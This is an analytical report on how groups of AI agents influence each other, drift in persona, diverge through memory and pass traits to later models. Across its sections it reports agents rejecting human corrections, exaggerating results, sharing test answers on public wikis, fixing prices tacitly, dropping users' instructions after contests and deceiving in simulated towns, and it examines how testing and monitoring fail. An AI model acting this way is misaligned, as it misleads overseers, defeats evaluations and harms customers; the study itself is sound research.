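A habit that is harmless in one agent can cause trouble when many agents share it. Anthropic started 30 copies of a model at the same time and asked them to build a game together. Eighteen gave their part of the project the same name. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. Each tried to get ahead by checking the queue frequently, up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117.

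Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. If one makes a mistake, many others are likely to make it too, which is a common-cause failure across the group. Thirty human programmers would have chosen more varied names, and some would probably have waited their turn. Anthropic expects less uniformity in real use, where agents have different histories and come from different developers.

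Discussion doesn't necessarily correct shared mistakes. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. All four agents knew the facts that favoured the worse option, but the facts that favoured the better one were each known to only one agent. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models were right only 17% to 36% of the time. People make the same mistake in such tests, because they tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

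False claims can also become more exaggerated as agents repeat them. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents from several developers share a chat room and work towards common goals. While working on poverty, the agents built a tool for checking eligibility for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that their tool was useful, and repeated that claim in later messages. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other organisations that Heifer was using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

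Human correction did not always help. The agents once spent a day looking for a document they had made up. When people told them it didn't exist, the agents took the correction as an attempt to deceive them, and their written history praised the decision to trust their "collective experience over official pronouncements". Kozobarich says that the agents usually accept corrections without trouble, and the project is a set of observations without controls, so it can't show how often such things happen. But it suggests one way oversight could fail even when people see the problem and try to fix it, because their message is one among many and the others all agree.

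### Copying on a public wiki

In all of these cases, someone had deliberately put the agents together. But in May and June 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents began exchanging notes on small public wikis without being asked to cooperate. The agents were working through timed series of questions, and those further along posted questions and answers that others could use. The public learned of this in September, when four outside researchers published the records. According to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the sites as improvised message boards. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, reports that the company had stayed quiet about it for weeks.

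Each agent lasted about an hour and kept no memory afterwards, yet the group developed common habits. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studied 1,201 of the account names the agents gave themselves. It found that an agent's chance of choosing an option was close to that option's share of what the agent could see. If two in ten recent names contained the word "Scout", about two in ten newcomers used it. A page that took up a fifth of the list of recent edits attracted about a fifth of the newcomers who joined a listed page.

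The agents followed nearby examples most closely. When the page they were writing on used one form of a term and recent edits elsewhere used another, they followed the page 72% of the time. Simple simulations came close to the real distribution of names and the popularity of pages, even though the simulated agents only copied and occasionally invented something new, without regard to quality or usefulness.

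De Marzo and colleagues conclude that anyone who writes first can steer such a group without access to the models or their instructions. Supervisors of a workplace full of agents might use this to establish good habits, but an outsider could use it too. The agents' short lives made them easier to steer, because none of them could remember how things were done before a habit started.

The evidence for copying is indirect, because the records show what agents could have read, not what they read. Agents writing on the same page often had the same task, so the task may account for some of the similarity. Copying also explains the form of the messages better than it explains why the agents started helping one another. Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) reports that the four researchers called their analysis preliminary and did not settle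 the agents' motives, because they could not see the internal reasoning, which OpenAI held.

### Moltbook, a social network for agents

Moltbook, launched in January 2026, is a much larger natural experiment. It works like the discussion site Reddit, but only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote, while people watch. Two early studies seem to contradict each other about whether the agents influence one another.

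In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 148,000 agents during the first month and concluded that the agents respond strongly to social rewards and enforce norms. To measure the response to rewards, they calculated what share of each agent's posts came after its most upvoted post. They counted a share above half as a sign that the reward had made the agent more active.

To look for norms, they used software to group similar posts and asked a language model whether each group followed a clear pattern. They found at least one clear pattern in 130 of the 189 communities they examined. They also studied a flood of posts about trading a digital token. In communities devoted to other subjects, 886 posts discussed the flood, and 305 of those complained about it.

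Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, studied whether taking part in the network changes what agents write. They found that the average meaning of posts stabilised within days, while individual posts stayed as varied as before. Each agent's posts changed little, and did not move towards what the community had rewarded or towards the agents it had interacted with. No agent kept a leading position for long.

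Both teams used the same software to represent the meaning of posts, so their studies differ mainly in what they measured. Feng and colleagues measured how much agents posted after a reward and looked for patterns within communities, whereas Li and colleagues looked for changes in individual agents. An agent can post more without changing what it says. A community can also have a recognisable style because similar agents joined it, even if none of them learned the style there.

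The results conflict more directly on whether rewards change what agents write about. Feng and colleagues report that after a popular post, an agent's posts moved further from its stated interests, but agents' writing was drifting from those interests anyway. Li and colleagues set out to separate this drift from the effects of social contact, so their result seems more reliable on this point.

The measure of reward is also weak. An agent that posts at a steady rate will score above half if its most popular post came early, and early posts may have had more attention while the site was new. Complaints about unwanted posts aren't quite enforcement unless they change what others do. The network also offered little opportunity for influence. About two-thirds of posts received no comments, and few pairs of agents commented on each other's posts.

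Nobody knows how much of the activity was the agents' own. For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected eight months of data, ending in October 2026. They cite an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Only about 185,000 agents ever posted or commented. The site had no way to check whether an agent was acting on its own, and people wrote the agents' initial instructions. Fewer than 1% of posts were flooded with spam, but those posts held about half of all the comments collected.

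De Marzo and colleagues argue that there was too much activity for people to have directed each exchange. That is probably true, but a simple script can also post thousands of messages without any human effort or decision by an AI model. On one day in February, posts about the token made up 96% of everything published. The number of agents active each week peaked at about 124,000 and then quickly fell by more than 90%.

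Moltbook is therefore weak evidence either that AI systems are forming societies or that they don't influence each other. Its agents had little to gain from reading one another's posts, whereas agents in the naming game earned points for matching and agents on the wiki could find answers they needed. Agents that place orders with each other or build on each other's code are more like those in the naming game and on the wiki, so they may not show the same inertia as the agents on Moltbook.

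### Influence, coordination and collusion

Influence, coordination and collusion against people are different things, though discussions of these findings often treat them as one. Influence means one system's output changes what another system does. Coordination means several systems' actions fit together, with or without an agreement. Collusion against people means systems work together to defeat the people who are supposed to control them.

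Most of the evidence concerns AI systems influencing one another. One model can pick up another's habit of flattery, or an agent can repeat a false claim about a charity, without the systems pursuing a common goal. Agents in the naming game do coordinate, but they are only following instructions to match their partners.

In a more troubling case, Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When the agents could send private messages, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. An economist would call this collusion, and it harms customers, but the agents were following their owners' instructions rather than rebelling.

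The wiki incident comes closest to collusion against people. The agents helped each other through tasks in ways their developers had not intended, and shared answers make a test less informative. Each agent may still have been trying only to complete its own task. That less easily explains why agents posted answers that could help only others, but they may have just been copying what earlier agents had done. Concluding that the agents intended to defeat their developers would require more evidence, such as private reasoning that mentions this aim.

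Peaceful coordination can also weaken control. In another Anthropic experiment, three copies of a model each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, without knowing about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon started sabotaging each other's work. Newer models were better at making peace, and 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In several of these, the agents held a contest between the three versions, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. The contests were a sensible way to end a pointless fight, but the agents settled a conflict between their users without asking those users.

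### Whether AI systems would unite

There are good reasons to doubt that AI systems would try to join forces against humanity, or that they could succeed. Companies and governments run most AI systems, and each owner wants its own systems to serve its interests, so it has a reason to pay for monitoring, including monitoring by other AI systems. Systems with different owners also often have opposing tasks, such as when a buyer's agent negotiates a price with a seller's agent.

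AI agents would also need to trust each other to conspire. An agent that received a proposal to deceive its owner couldn't easily tell whether the proposal came from another agent, a monitoring program or a person pretending to be an agent. Better ways for agents to verify each other's intentions would make conspiracy easier, but owners could probably use the same methods to verify their agents' intentions, which may help them keep control.

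This argument suggests that a worldwide conspiracy is unlikely as long as people monitor their systems competently. It is weaker if owners neglect monitoring to save money or keep up with competitors, or if the agents become much more capable than the tools used to check them. Different owners may also run copies of the same few models. Those copies could act alike without exchanging messages, as the 18 agents did when they chose the same name, so they would have less need to trust one another.

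A more important reply is that agents don't have to be united to cause harm. The agents that flooded the job queue were competing with each other. An owner who monitors an agent closely will stop it from acting against the owner, but has less reason to stop it from harming strangers. Suppose that every large landlord in a city uses an agent to set rents, and that the agents match each other's increases. Each landlord can read everything their agent writes and switch it off at any time, but none of them wants to, because the agents are making them money.

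Societies already deal with many harms of this kind, for instance through competition law. Authorities usually prove price-fixing by finding evidence of an agreement, such as messages between the companies. Anthropic's pricing agents left such evidence when they had a private channel, but when they didn't have one, they reached matching prices without leaving any messages.

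## How AI systems come to differ in character

Most of the experiments on groups of agents used copies of one model that started with little or no history. But agents in long-term use come from different developers, follow different instructions and build up different memories, so two agents in the same job may behave quite differently.

An AI system's personality here means a lasting, measurable pattern in its behaviour, such as how often it disagrees with people, exaggerates its results or breaks rules. The word implies nothing about inner experience. Researchers often call this pattern a persona, meaning the stable traits, tone and values that a system shows.

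### Training, instructions and memory

A language model can imitate many characters, and developers train it to play one, the helpful assistant. Ko and Geiping describe a view that developers never fully define this character, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training texts. Developers use different texts and graders, so their assistants differ in ways that nobody planned. A model may also pick up traits from another model when developers train it on that model's output.

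Owners can change an agent's behaviour with written instructions. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes an experiment on a social network for agents in which researchers edited the file describing each agent's personality. The agent told to explain things averaged 261 words per message, and the one told to be contrarian contradicted others the most. Such descriptions can affect behaviour even when an agent has a direct order. In *PEPA* (2026), which tested written personalities for robots, several agents received the same explicit command ten times, and the one with a lazy personality mostly chose to rest and save energy.

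An agent's memory is usually text that the agent writes while working and that software later feeds back to it. Two agents with the same model and instructions will record different events. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that as memory systems improve, agents may acquire unique personalities through experience. Some builders want this, and *Towards Human-Like Interaction* (2026) presents a design in which experience changes an agent's lasting traits within set limits.

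Developers control the training and owners write the instructions, but nobody chooses most of what ends up in an agent's memory.

### The Assistant Axis

In persona drift, a system gradually moves away from the persona it was given. Researchers can look for this drift in the system's answers or internal activity.

A language model processes text in stages, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a pattern in these numbers that shows how closely a model is keeping to its usual character. They had three openly available models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, pirate and ghost, and then answer the same questions as themselves. They averaged the activations across the answers for each role, then subtracted the average of all the roles from the average for the ordinary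 assistant.

The result is a list of numbers, v, that defines a direction from "playing some other character" to "being the assistant". If h is the list of activations during an answer, the dot product h·v gives the answer's position along this Assistant Axis. A low value means the model is far from its usual persona.

To check that the axis affects behaviour, the researchers added or subtracted a multiple of v while the models were running. Pushing a model away from the assistant end made it more willing to take on a new identity. When told to act as a debugger, Qwen 3 normally gave its real name and developer, but after a push it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience.

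The researchers then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three models stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. How close each answer was to the persona depended mostly on the user's latest message, which explained 53% to 77% of the variation. The drift therefore seems to be more a response to what the user keeps asking than an effect that builds up over the conversation.

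The researchers also put models into roles and then asked them harmful questions. The further a model had drifted from the assistant persona, the more often it tended to give harmful answers (a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52). Distance alone doesn't make a persona dangerous, though. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but only the demon role led to many harmful answers.

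Lu and colleagues tried to limit drift by keeping the activations from falling below a typical position on the axis. In two models, this cut harmful answers to role-playing attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) reports that other researchers have found directions for particular traits, which developers can use to monitor and control changes during training. These methods require access to a model's activations, which the developers of closed models have but their customers don't.

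### Drift in long coding sessions

People often use coding agents for hours at a time. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a long session changes how a model presents itself. They took a real session of 1,242 turns, copied it at 12 points, and gave each copy to a model along with an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. They discarded the copy after each answer so the questions couldn't affect the session. For comparison, the same model answered the same questions after an equal length of meaningless text. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it matched the usual manner of an AI assistant.

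Of 23 models from ten organisations, 17 shifted by at least 0.3 points. For example, a model might say it had no preferences after the filler text but name Python after the real session. The shift was usually present at the first point measured and did not grow. Summarising the older parts of a long session, as coding agents periodically do to save space, made almost no difference to the scores. A short reminder that the model was an AI assistant brought nearly all the models back to their usual manner.

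The measured shift depends heavily on which model grades it. When five models graded answers from a larger set of 57 sessions, they disagreed about whether scores had gone up or down on average, and their pooled result was a shift of only about 1% of the scale. They agreed more on which models shifted most. All 23 models read a session produced by Claude, so some may have been imitating Claude's style. Having a favourite programming language is harmless, but some models also gave much longer answers or broke simple formatting rules.

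Newer models vary just as widely. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.2 points and GPT-6 hardly at all. Long sessions therefore do not inevitably cause this kind of drift.

Differences in method may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Lu and colleagues, whose models stayed in character while coding. Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask personal questions, which resemble the messages that caused drift in Lu and colleagues' study. They also measured tone and stated preferences rather than activations. Pushing a model along one internal axis did not reproduce the changes in their scores. "Persona drift" may therefore cover several different effects, and a system that passes one test for it could fail another.

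Drift can also make agents more alike. *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026) cites simulations in which assigned personas decayed towards an average identity as conversations grew longer. Owners can slow this by repeating the full persona description, which reduced drift in the experiments in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026). That paper also warns that "stability is not validity", because the method will preserve a badly chosen persona too.

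### From identical agents to different ones

*Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2024) describes an early experiment with ten copies of Llama 2, a small model from 2023, on an empty grid. The agents began with no assigned personalities or memories. At each of 100 steps, they could move, message nearby agents and save a summary of their situation to memory.

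The researchers gave the agents the Myers–Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people into 16 personality types. Nine of the ten agents had the same type at the start, but the group contained five types by the end. The agents had also begun to mention caves, hills and treasure that did not exist, and these inventions spread among agents that were close enough to exchange messages.

The personality result is weak evidence. Many of the agents' scores were near the middle of the scale, where changing a few answers would change the type. Agents that could not exchange messages also diverged, though into fewer types. *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) points out that studies of this kind show agents diverging but do not isolate the mechanism.

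*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment that did try to isolate it. The researchers created a small online society of 50 agents, each with a fixed persona description and a memory that it wrote itself. The agents had no task, but they could post publicly, send private messages or join group chats. The researchers ran this society ten times from identical starting conditions to separate lasting patterns from accidents.

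The researchers tracked 37 measures, and 32 were stable across the ten runs. Their test for stability was lenient, allowing a standard deviation of up to 71% of the average, but most measures varied much less. Twenty-three pairs of agents became regular partners in at least four of the ten runs, compared with about 12 pairs expected from chance and each agent's sociability. The researchers did not find this pattern in ten runs with a different model, so it may depend on the set-up.

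They then tested how much persona and memory each shaped an agent's behaviour. They added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona, let it build up a memory, and gave this memory to 20 ordinary agents that kept their own personas. They also did the reverse, combining the authoritarian persona with the ordinary agents' memories. On 105 measures of behaviour, either change moved an ordinary agent about 60% of the way towards the authoritarian one. Memory had a slightly larger effect than persona.

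Memory seemed to matter even more in a running world, where the researchers also swapped the agents' conversation histories. The authoritarian agent had already stopped acting. An ordinary agent that received its memory and history also did nothing for 24 hours, while an unaltered copy of the ordinary agent took 49 actions. When the researchers swapped two active agents, one agent's regular partner stopped writing to that agent's old account and began writing to the account that now held the agent's memory.

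All 20 main swaps used the same authoritarian agent, the same model and the same world. A less extreme donor might have had less influence. Alisch and colleagues warn that a safety constraint that works when an agent is first deployed may become brittle once the agent has rewritten enough of its memory. They did not test any safety constraints, but the swaps make the warning plausible, because the agents' behaviour changed even though their original instructions were still in place.

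Agents' own accounts of how they have changed are a poor substitute for measuring their behaviour. *MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) let 25 agents compete for water and edit a description of their own values. Across nine runs, the agents added 111 moral rules for themselves, 27 of them about self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Nothing in the simulation made the agents keep these rules. Their prompts also asked them to compare their old and new selves, which may have encouraged this kind of language.

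### Characters in the AI Village

The AI Village, where agents turned a charity's rejection into a success story, also shows how memory can shape a single agent over months. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro often clicked in the wrong place and recorded each mistake as a software fault. Tekofsky explains in *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* why the agent was hard to correct. After 37 notes about broken software, it expected the next failed click to be another fault, and a person telling it that the software was fine added only one line against all the others. At one point the agent spent two weeks convinced that it was trapped, and published a plea for help.

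In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, a review of the project's first nine months and 19 models, Tekofsky also reports differences between developers' agents. OpenAI's agents repeatedly abandoned their goals to work on spreadsheets, while Anthropic's stayed on task but exaggerated their achievements. Agents also affected one another. For example, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, every other agent came to believe in it, and the group lost more than eight hours.

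The project ran only one instance of each model, so it can't show whether a habit came from the model's training or from that agent's memory. A fresh copy of Gemini might never have decided that it was trapped. Some habits disappeared within months. GPT-5.2 did not share o3's habit of leaving its work for spreadsheets, and Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks without expressing distress.

### Emergence World

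*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compared models more directly by running five simulated towns for 15 days each. Every town had ten agents filling the same set of roles, such as scientist, engineer and mediator, under the same rules against theft, violence, arson and deception. Agents had to maintain their energy to stay alive, and could propose and vote on new laws. Four towns each used a different model for all ten agents, and the fifth used a mixture of the four.

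| Model | Agents alive at the end of its own town | Actions that broke rules, own town | Actions that broke rules, mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The rule-breaking in the table consists of violence, theft and arson. Claude's town had none, and its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals. Grok's town collapsed within four days amid fighting and arson. The GPT-5-mini agents broke few rules but did not cooperate or vote, and they all died too. Gemini's agents all survived, but crime rose steadily. In the mixed town, three of the ten agents survived.

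Each model's record depends on what the researchers counted. Claude's town had no violent crime or theft, but it had the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, agents begged others for credits by claiming to have none, although the town's accounts showed they had some. In its elections, 98% of votes were in favour, and Akkil and colleagues treat anything above 85% as rubber-stamping.

Results from the mixed town suggest that an agent's character depends partly on the agents around it. Grok agents broke rules there at about a tenth of the rate they had among other Grok agents. Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to better-behaved neighbours. That may be right, but the neighbours also included two Gemini agents that committed 216 of the town's 237 offences. Claude agents broke slightly more rules than they had in their own town and had no confirmed deceptions.

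Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and say the broad outcomes were consistent, but they report figures from only one run of each, so readers can't tell how much the results vary by chance. The ten agents in each town share one history, so they can't stand in for repeated runs. A single early theft, for example, could set off reprisals that change how all ten behave. The comparison for Grok uses only three agents in one mixed town, so even a tenfold difference could partly be luck. The researchers also used cheaper models rather than each developer's best, and they don't claim to rank the developers.

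### Why differences make control harder

Developers usually test a few fresh copies of a model before releasing it to everyone. This works if all copies behave alike, but if agents change with their memories and those they interact with, testing one copy does not reliably show how the others will behave. In the mixed town, the three Gemini agents broke rules in 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6% of their actions. Their different roles may explain some of the gap, but a tester who had examined only the third agent would have greatly underestimated how often the first broke rules.

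Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents based on one model, and ten of them develop a dangerous habit after months of work. Tests of fresh copies of the model would not reveal the habit, because it is in the ten agents' memories. If the company instead tested 50 working agents chosen at random, the sample would have about a 60% chance of including none of the ten. The company would need to test about 260 to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and the test would still have to trigger the habit.

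Repairs become less predictable for the same reason. A company can send new instructions to all 1,000 agents at once, but each agent will combine them with a different memory. The experiments by Alisch and colleagues suggest that old memories could keep influencing an agent after its instructions change.

Owners have some advantages over employers of people. They can read an agent's memory, copy the agent and question the copy without disturbing the original, as Ding and colleagues did with coding sessions. They can also delete the memory and start again. However, the memory may hold months of useful knowledge about customers and past work, and an owner who has seen nothing go wrong has little reason to give that up.

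Differences in character may also lead people to trust some systems too much. Most people take language as a strong sign of a mind. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* describes an experiment in which babies of 12 to 13 months treated a furry box as an agent when an adult talked to it and it beeped back in turn. People who work with an AI system every day may similarly come to feel that they know it. They might then rely on it for new tasks because it has always seemed careful and honest, even though it has no record at those tasks.

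No experiment described here tests that last step, but there is good reason to worry about it. Judging a colleague by character works fairly well because a person's manner and conduct develop together over years and are hard to fake for long. But an AI system's manner can come from a few lines of instructions, and it can stay the same when a developer replaces the model underneath. People can also make the reverse error and think a model is going wrong because it has started to talk about its favourite programming language, when its work is as good as before.

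### Diversity as protection

There is also a strong case for variety among AI systems. If every bank used the same model to assess loans, one flaw could lead them all to make the same bad loans, and a borrower wrongly rejected by one bank would be rejected by all of them. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier work by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that a shared rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than a variety of less accurate rules would.

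The same reasoning applies to loss of control. If the world has many kinds of AI system, they are less likely to all fail at once, and one kind could help detect or contain another's failure. Emergence World is a mild example, in which the mixed town did worse than Claude's and Gemini's towns but avoided the complete collapse of the other two. Someone who didn't know beforehand which model would fail might reasonably prefer the mixture.

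This gives less protection when different systems make the same mistakes, as they often do. Models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, according to research cited in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), so counting providers can overstate how diverse a set of models is. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which coding agents using 23 models wrote 48 versions of the same program. Diversity helped, but many versions shared faults, and the failures were far from independent.

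Averaging forecasts from several AI models helps much less when the models make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of different models had an average correlation of 0.77. When k equally good forecasters have errors with correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts reduces error only as much as averaging k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Adding more models would help little, because the equivalent number cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.3.

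That calculation may make the models look more alike than they are, because when something surprising happens, even forecasters who think in completely different ways will be wrong together. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the related point that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect, and that different reasonable baselines can lead to very different conclusions.

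Differences that arise by accident are probably not the most protective. A thousand agents built on the same model may differ in tone, habits and memories, which makes them harder to test, yet they may all share a blind spot from their training. An owner who wants one system to catch another's mistakes would do better to choose models with different training and check that they fail on different cases.

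## What passes from one generation of models to the next

Deleting an agent's memory also deletes whatever character the agent built up there. A trait that gets into the training of later models is harder to remove, because it can turn up in systems that never had contact with the original. Researchers use the term "lineage" for a chain of models in which each model learns from data the previous one produced.

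Models now contribute to their successors at several stages. They write textbooks, worked solutions and sample conversations that developers use as training data. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a growing share of web text comes from models and developers collect it for the next round of training. Models also grade answers during reinforcement learning, so a grader's preferences can affect a model that never reads anything the grader wrote. They help with research too, by writing training code, running experiments and testing new models. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes automated audits in which one model questions another across many scenarios to look for unwanted behaviour before release.

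### Learning from numbers

Some inherited traits are easy to see. If a model flatters people, the conversations it writes will contain flattery, which a developer can search for and remove. Subliminal learning is harder to stop because the trait passes from one model to another through data that contains no reference to it.

Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes and extends their experiment. Cloud and colleagues told a language model that it loved owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and trained a second copy of the same model on the rest. The second copy then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than an unaltered copy did. In another version, the first model had learned to behave badly in general. A model trained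 on its numbers picked up the bad behaviour too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

The likely reason is that both models start with the same internal numbers. A liking for owls slightly changes the first model's internal activity, which changes the digits it produces. Training adjusts the student until it produces similar digits, and the same adjustment reproduces some of the liking for owls. Cloud and colleagues proved part of this mathematically. If teacher and student share a starting point, a small enough step of training the student to imitate the teacher, on any data, can't move the student further from the teacher, as measured by the objective the teacher was trained on. Their attempts to pass traits between different models mostly failed, although other researchers have since managed it using ordinary language instead of numbers.

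Gisler and colleagues also used ordinary language. They told a model to love a particular animal and had it reword 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals. A second model threw out any version that changed the meaning. When the favourite was dolphins, copies trained on the rewordings chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than copies trained on rewordings by a model with no favourite. For eagles, the difference was 11 points. The effect was small for wolves and elephants, and for owls it was too small to distinguish from chance. The dolphin effect was almost as strong (18 points) when the model told to love dolphins reworded insults about them, though a developer who read that training data would expect it to have the opposite effect.

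Students often inherit a trait closely related to their teacher's instead of the exact trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave each teacher one favourite from a list of 30, such as 30 colours or 30 cities, and measured which of the 30 gained most in the student. In 75% of 900 tests, another option gained more than the teacher's favourite. For instance, a teacher that favoured emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. The teacher's own favourite still came first about 25% of the time, compared with 3% by chance.

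### Ten generations of owls

These experiments all stop after one step, but Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran ten in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 90 question-and-answer pairs in which every answer named the owl. This copy then continued 30,000 number sequences, and a filter kept only the completions made up of digits, spaces and punctuation. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on those completions, had it continue number sequences too, and repeated the process up to the tenth generation. Only the first model in each lineage was trained on text about owls.

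They ran three lineages this way. To measure the trait, they asked each model 20 questions that called for a choice of animal, three times each, and counted the answers that mentioned owls. They also subtracted the original model's activations from those of the owl-trained models to get a direction, much as Lu and colleagues did for the assistant persona. They then measured how far each later model had moved along it.

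| | Model taught to prefer owls | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers mentioning owls | 100% | 55.6% | 21.1% |
| Internal signal, compared with the first model's | 100% | 71–80% | 56–58% |

The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers, so 21.1% is clear evidence of an effect from ten generations earlier. The biggest loss came at the first step, when the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. After that, the behaviour kept weakening while the internal signal stayed almost constant.

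The gap between the two measures was widest when the researchers removed Qwen's default system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before every conversation and was present throughout training. Without it, the tenth-generation models mentioned owls in none of their 180 answers, but the internal signal was still present on all 20 questions, at more than a quarter of its strength in the first model.

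To test whether that signal could still produce the behaviour, the researchers subtracted the original model's activations from those of a tenth-generation model. They then added the difference to the original model's activations while it answered questions without a system prompt. At the strongest setting, the original model named owls 19% of the time. It never did so when the difference came from a lineage with no owl training. A tester who counted answers given without a system prompt would have concluded that the trait was gone.

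Examining the model's internals would not necessarily have helped that tester. Vo and colleagues knew which trait they were looking for and still had the models that started each lineage. Someone examining the tenth generation for an unknown trait would have neither advantage. The test with added activations needs only the late-generation model and the original, but the tester would still have to notice that unusually many answers were about owls.

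The study covers one harmless preference in one small model, and its lineages are not typical. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three because an unusually large share of the first model's output passed the filter. They trained eight such first models that differed only by chance. All eight named owls every time, but the filter removed about 98% of the number sequences from two of them. In a separate lineage, the first model mostly answered with words, so almost nothing was left to train the next model on and the trait died out. Every generation also started from a fresh copy of the same original model, whereas real developers replace the original model from time to time.

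### The dispute over low-rank training

Vo and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that takes less computing power than full fine-tuning. A language model stores most of its numbers in large grids. Full fine-tuning can change every number in a grid, but LoRA leaves the original grid W₀ unchanged and learns a correction, the product of two narrow grids B and A, so the new grid is W = W₀ + BA. The rank is the width of the narrow grids. For a 4,000 by 4,000 grid, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 16 adjusts 128,000, or 0.8% as many.

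Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested subliminal learning at different ranks in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. In one test, the original Qwen model named wolves 8.9% of the time. Students of a teacher model that favored wolves named them 50.4% of the time at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512, and the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also mostly disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing, and it never appeared in Llama 3.1, another open model. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of a few settings. Researchers cited by Vo and colleagues also found it reliably only at low rank, but they see this as a clue to how the effect works rather than a reason to dismiss it.

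For the slow scenario, who trains models in this way matters more than which side is right. Companies that adapt an open model for their own use have the most reason to worry, because they often choose LoRA, which is cheap, and may well train the model on text from one of its relatives. The evidence is much weaker for a leading developer that builds a new model from scratch and adjusts all of its numbers. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but they trained those models through a service whose method OpenAI doesn't disclose, so the result can't settle the question.

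Traits can also pass between models without subliminal learning, through text that shows them openly. Gisler and colleagues expect that traits would usually spread this way outside the laboratory, where developers don't filter their data down to digits.

### What would remain after a century

Between the first and tenth generations, the share of answers mentioning owls fell by an average of about 10% per generation. If that rate continued, the share in generation n would be 55.6% × 0.898ⁿ⁻¹. At one generation a year, about one answer in 76,000 would mention owls after a century.

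However, the decline slowed from about 14% per generation in the first half of the experiment to 7% in the second. A power law, 55.6% × n^−0.42, passes through the same two measurements and gives 8% in generation 100. Vo and colleagues consider their behavioural figures too noisy to favour any particular curve. The internal signal, though, closely follows a power law. If that continued, generation 100 would still have 45% of the first model's signal, but no one has run a lineage nearly that long.

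On either curve, a trait gets weaker if nothing renews it. Traits that are visible in the training text don't seem to keep growing stronger over successive rounds of training either. Vo and colleagues describe an experiment with seven such traits. The traits usually faded or held steady, and in the rare runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

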